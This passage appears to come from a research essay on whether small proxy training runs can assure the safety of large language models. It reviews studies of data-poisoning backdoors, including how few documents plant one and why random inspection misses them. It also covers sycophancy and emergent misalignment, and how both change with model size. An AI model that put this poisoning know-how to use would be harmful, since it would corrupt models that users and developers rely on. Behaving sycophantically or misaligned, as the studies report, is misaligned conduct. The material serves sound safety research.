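None of the models reliably learned the behaviour from 100 documents. With 250 or 500 documents, the attack succeeded at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

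The number of poisoned documents needed is only roughly constant across model sizes. Graphs published by Anthropic show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by at least 400 in the others. The effect appeared after about 150 to 250 documents in the smallest model, but after 100 to 125 in the two largest, so larger models may need slightly fewer. The researchers tried only three quantities, so the minimum could also differ between sizes by up to a factor of 2.5 without their noticing.

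Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text. But at a fixed model size, varying the amount of clean text fourfold also made little difference, so dilution itself seems to have had little effect.

Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch to German after a trigger, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate mattered much more than dataset size. Lowering it 16-fold raised the number needed from 20 to 90. A limit on the number of poisoned examples would therefore be valid only for a given range of training settings.

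### What a percentage limit would allow

Suppose a developer repeats the experiment with the 600-million-parameter model, finds that 100 poisoned documents do no harm, and turns this into a limit for all future models. At 1,680 tokens per document, 100 documents make up 0.0014% of the small model's 12 billion training tokens. The table shows how many documents that percentage would allow at each size:

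| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents allowed at 0.0014% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 333 | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1,167 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 2,167 | 0.00016% |

The limit is safe for the smallest model but too lax at 2 billion parameters. At 13 billion, it allows almost nine times the number of documents that created a backdoor. For a run of 17 trillion tokens, as long as Trinity Large's, it would allow about 142,000 documents.

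Limiting poisoned documents to a percentage of the dataset is the same mistake as limiting a tank's stirring speed when tip speed determines the damage. A fixed percentage allows more poisoned documents as the dataset grows. A limit of 100 documents would have worked at every model size in the experiment.

A fixed number is much harder to enforce, however. Suppose a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, documents average 1,000 tokens, and an inspector checks a million of them at random, recognising every poisoned one. The inspector is almost certain to find at least one poisoned document if the dataset has 12 billion tokens. The chance falls to 62% at 260 billion tokens and to about 1.5% at 17 trillion.

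### When the share does matter

The number of documents predicts whether this backdoor works, but it isn't enough to predict the effect of every kind of unwanted text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages such as book extracts and invented biographies into training data, repeating some of them up to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, models trained on more text memorised less, so dilution helps to protect a password or a private address. But the 8-billion-parameter models memorised passages after fewer repetitions than the smaller ones. These results don't show which effect will be larger when a developer increases both model size and data.

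Damage to general quality also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found approximately:

Δ = C·ε^a

Both C and a rose with model size in their experiments, so even a limit on the share might need adjusting as models grow.

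A developer may therefore need a limit on the number of documents for backdoors and a limit on the share for general quality.

### Evidence from 2026

A study with a different aim gives further support to the constant-number result. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company or brand over a competitor, with no trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and reported the poisoned share. Multiplying that share by the size of the dataset gives the number of poisoned tokens:

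| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured name (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

When poisoned tokens made up 0.001% of the training data, the effect was almost four times as large in the bigger model. The two models shifted by similar amounts when they were trained on about the same number of poisoned tokens, even though the shares differed tenfold. The models are small and the planted preference is simple, but the results fit the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow.

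More complex behaviour seems to need many more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made an agent (a model that runs commands on a computer) run a harmful command. In single runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of test prompts with about 500,000 poisoned documents, but on only 1.4% with 2,500. All these runs used 100 billion tokens, so we can't tell from them whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows.

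Hu and colleagues compared three model sizes using a different kind of trigger, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. After later training on clean data, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts at 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. This measure is generous because it counts a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeds, so an attack that worked on 5% of attempts would score about 81%. But the success rate rose steeply with size, and the number and share of poisoned documents can't explain the rise because they were the same for all three models. However, the smallest model trained on far more text for its size, 167 tokens per parameter compared with 25 for the largest.

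Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when the prompt contained the name Michael, but it never did. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts containing the name and for none without it.

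Clarke and colleagues explain that the name always appears with the same task in the poisoned examples, so those examples alone don't establish which of the two the German goes with. Clean examples of that task without the name rule out the task. The effect still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and when there are few of them, too much clean data weakens it. A developer who tested the poisoned data alone would have passed it as harmless, because the acceptable amount of poisoned data depends on the clean data around it.

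### Survival through later training

Souly and colleagues measured their main results right after pretraining, but users interact with a model only after further training. In a separate test, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch to German after a trigger, then fine-tuned it to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared. However, the fine-tuning directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer could not do without knowing about the backdoor.

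Results conflict on whether training on clean preference data, which teaches a model to favour better answers, disables a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that it disabled one planted by fine-tuning in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the same type of training barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 92.0% to 91.3%.

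Studies also disagree about whether larger models retain more of the poisoning after later training. Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of their planted preference. After instruction tuning, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest models kept less than 15%. This may be because a preference affects ordinary answers, so ordinary training can correct it, while a backdoor stays inactive until the trigger appears, although the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning* was also inactive and did not survive. Until someone explains these differences, a developer can't assume that later training will remove poisoning from a large model because it did so in a small one.

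### Agreeing with users

Other safety properties, such as sycophancy, can change with model size even when no one has tampered with the data. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even against the evidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an early study by Perez and colleagues in which larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer.

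*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same in PaLM models on questions of opinion with no correct answer. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% between 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning also increased it.

Later evidence doesn't support a general rule about how sycophancy changes with model size. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) challenged models on answers they had already given, and found that sycophancy increased with size in the Qwen family but did not decrease in Llama 2. In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which tested small models that score images, sycophancy fell as size increased, with a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of size. However, the reported significance level implies that this correlation is based on only six models, so it is weaker evidence than it appears.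 *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers. The 70-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive, but models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters varied widely.

Part of the confusion may come from treating different behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 model versions from five lineages at successive stages of training. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The pretrained models mostly did not abandon an answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. A developer who tested only pretrained proxies could detect the first behaviour but would probably miss the second, whatever the proxies' size.

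### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express violent or deceptive views on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for it in GPT-4o and 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then scored both from 0 to 10 on how well-behaved their answers were. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored, for the five open models with a significant difference on at least one of two random seeds:

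| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two models showed a significant effect on both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, also showed the effect. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the effect was 0.67. A developer who ran the same test on an 8-billion-parameter proxy would probably have found no effect.

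The apparent threshold depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became significantly worse behaved, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Medical advice is closer to the test questions about harm, so some of that decline may reflect what fine-tuning taught the models directly. An earlier study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters found a weak trend toward larger models being less affected, but it was not statistically significant.

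Training length also matters. In five of the seven runs where insecure code had a significant effect, stopping early avoided the effect while still letting the model learn at least 90% of the task. The researchers also chose each model's learning rate by a rule of thumb. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from how long each run continued after the model had learned the task.

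Most comparisons of sycophancy and emergent misalignment across model sizes use models that companies have already released, which differ in data, architecture and later training as well as size. The poisoning experiments control the training recipe much better, but their largest model has 13 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the largest disclosed sizes. To isolate the effect of size up to that scale, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with one recipe, give each the same later training, and measure these behaviours with several random seeds. For backdoors, the developer would also have to vary the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text separately, because increasing both together cannot show which one matters.

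## Whether sudden changes invalidate a design space built at small scale

Several results from small models failed abruptly at larger sizes. A critic could use these cases to argue that developers should not rely on small models at all:

1. A design space built at small scale gives assurance at full size only if the relation it describes between settings and quality also holds at full size.
2. That relation changes abruptly as models grow.
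3. A design space built on small models therefore gives no assurance about a target run.

The cases support a narrower conclusion. Some abrupt changes are predictable, and some gradual ones are just as harmful.

### Whether the relation has to stay the same

Small-scale experiments map D(n₀), where D(n) is the set of settings that give acceptable quality at size n and n₀ is the size of the small version. If assurance required exactly the same settings to work at size n, almost no process would qualify. A stirring speed that is safe at 1 litre can damage the product at 1,000 litres, and a learning rate that suits a narrow model can make a wide one diverge.

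Assurance needs something weaker, a known rule T that converts small-scale settings into full-size ones:

if x is in D(n₀), then T(x) is in D(n)

If only shear can damage a product, the rule T divides the stirring speed by ten when every length grows tenfold. muP gives a similar rule for adjusting the learning rate as a model gets wider. ICH allows for such rules by asking companies to describe a design space that spans several scales in scale-independent parameters. The first premise is therefore true only if "also holds" means "holds after conversion by a known rule".

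König and colleagues take a related condition from the social sciences, where researchers also have to apply results from one setting to another. They ask whether an estimate is reliable given the number of runs (statistical validity), whether the change really caused the difference (internal validity), whether the effect carries over to the target recipe (external validity), and whether the experiment measured what the researchers wanted to know (construct validity). Proxy models do well on statistical and internal validity. Their weak point is external validity, which requires:

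τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = τ(*a*, *y*; ψ′)

The change *a* must have the same effect on the outcome *y* in the target recipe ψ as in the proxy recipe ψ′. Construct validity suffers when researchers save resources by changing the treatment or test instead of shrinking the model. For example, privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same text several times to estimate how much it would memorise in pretraining, where each text usually appears once. König and colleagues argue that this overestimates the privacy leak.

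A developer who only has to choose between two datasets doesn't need the effect to be the same size in the proxy and the target. If dataset A gives a loss 0.05 lower than dataset B in the proxy and 0.01 lower in the target, A is still the right choice. For a design space, even equal effects are not enough, because it has to keep quality within limits. Suppose a safety measure cuts a harmful behaviour from 3% of answers to 1% in the proxy, and from 12% to 10% in the target. The reduction is two percentage points in both, but if the limit is 2%, only the proxy meets it.

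### How often the changes are abrupt

Pretraining loss usually changes smoothly with scale, as the forecasts for GPT-4 and Delphi show. The range of settings that give a good loss can even widen as models grow. Lourie and colleagues estimated that the number of independent settings that mattered near the best combination fell towards one as models grew larger. However, models with normalisation layers placed after each main calculation became only slightly easier to tune. The study tested models only up to 268 million parameters. A wide range of settings that are good for loss may also include some that are bad for safety.

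Individual abilities change less regularly with scale than loss does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the extrapolation methods that work for loss fail at phase transitions. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that scoring rules can create apparent jumps, but reports discontinuities in small models even with continuous internal measures. If real transitions also occur in small models, researchers can at least study them with little compute.

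The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes the sweeping claim that unsafe propensities "tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale". The evidence on sycophancy and emergent misalignment is more mixed. The second premise therefore holds for only some attributes.

A gradual change can also invalidate a limit set at small scale. In the poisoning experiments, a percentage limit that was safe at 600 million parameters was too lax at 2 billion, although there was no sudden change between the two. The best amount of web filtering also changes gradually with compute. The developer therefore needs to know how the boundary moves with scale.

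### Five kinds of break

The failures differ in what they do to a design space:

| Break | Example | Effect on the design space |
|---|---|---|
| A jump made by the scoring rule | Much of GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition | Survives, if the limit applies to a measure that changes gradually |
| A threshold in a quantity that can be tracked | Thermal runaway, attention logits | Must be restated in terms of that quantity |
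| A trend that reverses | Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning | Must shrink to the sizes and amounts of data tested |
| A state or ability absent from every small run | Ritonavir's Form II | Gives no assurance about that attribute |
| A recipe changed along with size | Trinity Large | Gives no assurance until small runs have tested the new recipe |

When the scoring rule causes the jump, a developer can sometimes convert a limit on the whole task into a limit on each step. Suppose a dangerous task has ten steps, a model has to get all of them right, and the developer wants it to succeed less than 1% of the time. If errors are independent, the limit is a success rate of about 63% per step. A proxy that gets 40% of steps right would complete the task about once in 10,000 attempts, so a test of the whole task would probably record no successes. The success rate per step would still show how close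 the proxy was to the limit. Real errors are rarely independent, so the converted limit needs a safety margin.

Restating a design space works only if the developer knows which quantity to track and at what value it becomes dangerous. Semenov's theory gives both for thermal runaway, but Wortsman and colleagues had to find the danger level for attention logits by experiment.

A reversal is harder because the trend before it points in the wrong direction. The pattern of errors around a fitted curve may give warning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, recommends inspecting these errors as well as the fitted exponent. Systematic errors, such as the largest models all falling slightly above the curve, may mean that the formula is missing a change of regime or an effect of the data. But this check can reveal only a reversal that has already begun to affect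 the proxies.

The critic's argument holds for states and abilities that are absent from every small run. Even then, the rest of the design space can remain useful, just as Abbott's measurements of ritonavir's potency remained correct after Form II appeared.

A break can also move from one row of the table to another as knowledge improves. Once Abbott's chemists had Form II, which had been absent from every earlier batch, they could track it, measure its solubility and design a process that controlled which crystal grew. ICH expects such changes and notes that a company may want to expand, reduce or redefine its design space as it learns more.

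Trinity Large is weak evidence for the argument because its recipe changed along with its size. ICH asks applicants to highlight the parameters they did not vary during development. For Trinity, those parameters would have included the number of experts, the number used per token and the sequence length.

### Limits of the comparison with drugs

A drug maker scales up to produce more of the same drug, while an AI developer scales up to get a more capable model. A small proxy model may therefore pass a safety test only because it isn't capable of the unsafe behavior being tested. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, small models seemed to resist instructions planted in their input, but larger models were able to follow them.

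Capability and safety can also improve at different rates. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested how well language models plan the actions of robots. Across 18 open models, the share of safe plans rose with model size only 0.45 times as fast as the share of workable plans. Safety intention, the study's measure of safety awareness, rose only 0.17 times as fast as the share of workable plans and stayed between 38% and 57%. The study treats the share of safe plans as roughly the product of planning ability and safety intention, and concludes that larger models were safer mainly because they planned better.

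A developer who sets a limit only on the safety rate can record an improvement even as the model produces more plans that are workable and unsafe. If planning ability doubles from 40% to 80% while safety intention stays at 50%, the safety rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but so does the share of tasks for which the model produces a workable and unsafe plan.

Another difference is that a drug maker produces many batches and gradually learns how much they vary, whereas a frontier developer often has only one model. If chance affects which abilities that model acquires, the developer sees only one outcome. But every copy of the model has the same weights, so tests on one copy apply to all of them. A test on one batch of capsules gives little information about a rare fault in the next.

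A design space is useful to an AI developer even though the recipe has to work only once. Transferred settings usually miss the best values by some amount, and developers sometimes change them partway through a run, as Arcee did with its z-loss. The design space around the planned recipe shows how large an error the run can tolerate.

The comparison is weakest where it relies on physics, because engineers can derive how power, mixing and heat scale from well-tested laws, while a scaling law for loss is a fitted curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that such a curve summarises one regime without identifying the mechanism. It lists contamination, saturation, a change in the data and qualitative changes in behaviour as places where scaling can break. Drug makers do not always have a theory to rely on either, and in this respect training a model is more like growing cells or crystals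 than stirring a tank. Genzyme could not fully explain the differences between its batches, and nobody has established what produced the first seeds of Form II.

### Checkpoints and tests before release

Developers can answer the argument by testing the large model itself, which doesn't depend on the small models' predictions being correct. They can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through the run, and they can test the finished model before release.

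A partly trained checkpoint of the target run is a better proxy than a small model in one respect, because it already has the target's width, depth and number of experts. After a tenth of the training text, the developer has to extrapolate only across a tenfold increase in text, not across model size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes forecasting baselines that use such checkpoints alongside smaller, fully trained models. It also cites a study in which capabilities generally emerged at similar stages in different runs, although some runs differed substantially. The timing in an earlier run can therefore help predict the timing in a later one, but the two may not match.

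Tests of a raw checkpoint can be misleading because the developer has not yet lowered the learning rate or trained the model to follow instructions, and some forms of sycophancy appear only after that later training. The developer can partly address this by copying the checkpoint, running a short version of the later training phases on the copy, and testing it. Using fewer test questions can also make the results unreliable. König and colleagues cite evidence that methods for estimating a benchmark score from a small subset of its questions fail for the best models, which are the ones a frontier developer most needs to measure.

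Monitoring also has to warn early enough, which it did not do for Trinity Large. Even a timely warning does not recover the computation already used.

Testing the finished model is the stronger reply because it requires no assumption about scale. It still has to be the right test, as the Myozyme and backdoor cases show. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating frontier systems as not fully mature, partly because their capabilities are broad and depend on context. It notes that some developers could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models.

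Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion requests could still produce 300,000 failures. The estimate applies only if the tests resemble real use.

ICH's principle that companies cannot test quality into a product applies here. Testing can stop a bad model from reaching users, but it doesn't produce a good one. A developer who relies on these tests for safety has accepted part of the critic's conclusion, because the assurance then comes from testing the finished model rather than from the small-scale design space.

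### A verification protocol for one target run

The four items that EMA and FDA suggest for a verification protocol can be adapted to a training run. Suppose a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model uses 400 billion parameters for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, the run requires roughly 10²⁶ operations. The largest proxy run required 10²³ operations, a thousandth as many, and used 13 billion parameters per token and 1.3 trillion tokens.

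Each column of this table corresponds to one of the four items:

| Not verified at full size | Risk to the model | Whether existing controls can handle it | Additional control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, from a rule fitted to the proxies | Attention logits grow until training diverges | Partly, but the loss may reveal the problem late | Record the largest logit in each layer and clip it above a set level |
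| Length of the run | Experts collapse after a long stable period | Not reliably, because expert loads can look balanced beforehand | Record the router biases and train one small model for the full length |
| More experts than in any proxy | Routing fails | No, because no small run has tested the change | Train a proxy with the new number of experts first |
| Larger dataset | The model rereads scarce text more often than the proxies did | No, because proxies with the full scarce dataset hide the effect | Reduce the scarce sources in the proxies in proportion |
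| Number of poisoned documents | Someone plants a backdoor | No, if the limit is a percentage | Limit the number and control the sources |
| Abilities absent from the proxies | A dangerous ability appears | Partly, through tests of the finished model | Forecast from fine-tuned or hinted proxies and test at set points in the run |

Some of these controls need little compute. A model that uses 400 million parameters per token could train on all 40 trillion tokens with about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the target's compute. This would test the effect of a long run separately from that of a large model, but it could not reveal a failure that occurs only when the two are combined.

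The control needing the most compute would be a verification run of 10²⁴ operations, 1% of the target's compute, with about 40 billion parameters active per token and 4 trillion tokens. It would follow the target's recipe as closely as possible. The developer would write down the expected loss, largest logits, expert loads and safety scores beforehand, and compare them with the results before using any of those results to fit the forecast. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends a held-out run like this, along with runs using several random seeds, before using a fitted curve to allocate a larger budget.

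A small forecast error in the verification run can imply a large one in the target run. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* explains that uncertainty in the exponent matters more the further a run is from the proxies on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the verification run uses ten times the compute of the largest proxy, and its excess loss (the loss above the irreducible floor) is 5% higher than forecast. If only the exponent is wrong, a target run with a thousand times that proxy's compute will have an excess loss 1.05³ times the forecast, or about 16% higher. An error in the floor would need a different correction, so the developer should find out which is wrong before starting the target run.

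For each measurement, the protocol should also state the level at which the developer changes a setting, returns to an earlier checkpoint or stops the run. If the largest logit exceeds its forecast, for example, the developer would lower the learning rate and investigate why the forecast was wrong.

For biological drugs, the EMA also expects evidence that quality attributes are comparable before and after a change. The AI version would apply only to attributes that should stay the same, because abilities that are supposed to improve would need forecasts instead. To check comparability, the developer could give the largest proxy, the verification run and the target the same later training and safety tests, with limits agreed in advance.

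### Why larger runs are still needed

The verification run uses a hundredth of the target's compute, so it is itself a proxy, and König and colleagues' objection to relying on proxies alone still applies. A failed forecast at 10²⁴ operations would show that the design space is wrong, while a successful one would make the target more predictable without ruling out a change between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models of up to 34 million parameters that predicted the loss well at 268 million, but they advise against choosing a design by extrapolating much further. They compare designs at sizes close to those they tested, and ask separately whether the search for settings was thorough, whether tuning gets easier as models grow, whether loss still tracks ability, and whether a scaling law appears at all. These checks can reveal a fragile recipe even when its extrapolated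 loss looks good.

On this point, König and colleagues take a similar position to the drug regulators, who also want evidence from production equipment. The main difference is that EMA and FDA allow an exemption for scale-independent design spaces, which an AI developer could not obtain with small runs alone. König and colleagues also accept other support, including theory and a record of successful predictions in the literature, and they cite pretraining loss as an outcome with a good record.

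A developer could therefore be reasonably confident in a loss forecast before the target run begins, if the recipe stays the same. For an ability that no proxy has shown, the first direct evidence may come from the target run, which also makes the product.

### Whether finding the edge of failure should be required

ICH treats finding the edge of failure as helpful but optional. The case for requiring it is stronger in AI training, at least at small scale, because a failed run of a small model wastes little compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run of a 1-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, if the training text grows in proportion to model size. Twenty deliberate failures at the smaller size would use less than a third of the compute of one larger run.

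The edge can also move towards the planned settings as models grow. In this invented example, the developer has measured the first three rows and extrapolated the other two:

| Parameters | Planned learning rate | Lowest rate at which training fails | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.0040 | 0.060 | 15 |
| 1 billion | 0.0024 | 0.019 | 7.9 |
| 10 billion | 0.00145 | 0.0060 | 4.1 |
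| 100 billion | 0.00088 | 0.0019 | 2.2 |
| 1 trillion | 0.00053 | 0.00060 | 1.1 |

Every proxy trains successfully at its planned rate, so a developer who tests only those rates sees no problem. A developer who also measures the safety factor would see it shrinking and could infer that a rate 20% above the plan would probably ruin the largest run. They could then lower the rate or use a method such as QK-Clip, and check whether the edge has moved.

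Developers could also look for the edge in other parts of the recipe by adding poisoned documents until a harmless backdoor appears, repeating scarce text more often until the loss worsens, or making routing less even until experts collapse. Testing at least three model sizes would help, since two points cannot show whether the trend is bending.

Requiring developers to find the edge of failure at full scale would be hard to justify. They would have to ruin frontier runs deliberately, and drug regulators do not demand the equivalent from drug companies. The requirement also would not help with an unknown failure. Abbott could have varied every setting in its process without finding the edge created by Form II, because no seed crystals of that form were present.

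### What the EU Code and a US draft ask for

In Europe, the main guidance for developers of the most advanced models is a code of practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The hypothetical target run above would exceed that threshold, while its largest proxy would use a hundredth of that number of operations.

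No measure in the chapter sets out how much weight to give evidence from smaller training runs, but several provisions concern changes with scale. Companies that sign the code agree to run light tests throughout a model's development, at trigger points they can define by training compute. They also agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. They can base these estimates partly on surveys and combined forecasts, so the provision does not require them to run scaling experiments.

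The full assessment must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. Companies must also add a safety margin that accounts for several uncertainties, including how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer whose forecasts had often been wrong would therefore have a reason to use a wider margin.

A reader looking for rules on small-scale evidence could misread two terms in the chapter. The chapter lists scaling laws as an example of information to report, but only if they suggest new ways to improve capabilities. It uses "external validity" to mean that a test result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test, whereas König and colleagues use the term for whether an effect carries over from one training recipe to another.

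The second draft of NIST's voluntary guidelines on deliberate misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), lists the difficulty of predicting capabilities as one of the main challenges. More data, compute or parameters can improve performance, but NIST considers these quantities imprecise guides to what a model will be able to do. NIST also warns that performance on one task may not reliably predict performance on another, even if the two seem related.

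The European Commission's chapter comes closest to letting evidence carry over between models in its rule on "similarly safe or safer" models. A company can skip some requirements, such as independent outside testing, if a new model compares well enough with a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A substantially more capable model would not qualify, so its developer would have to do the full assessment however well the smaller models had behaved.
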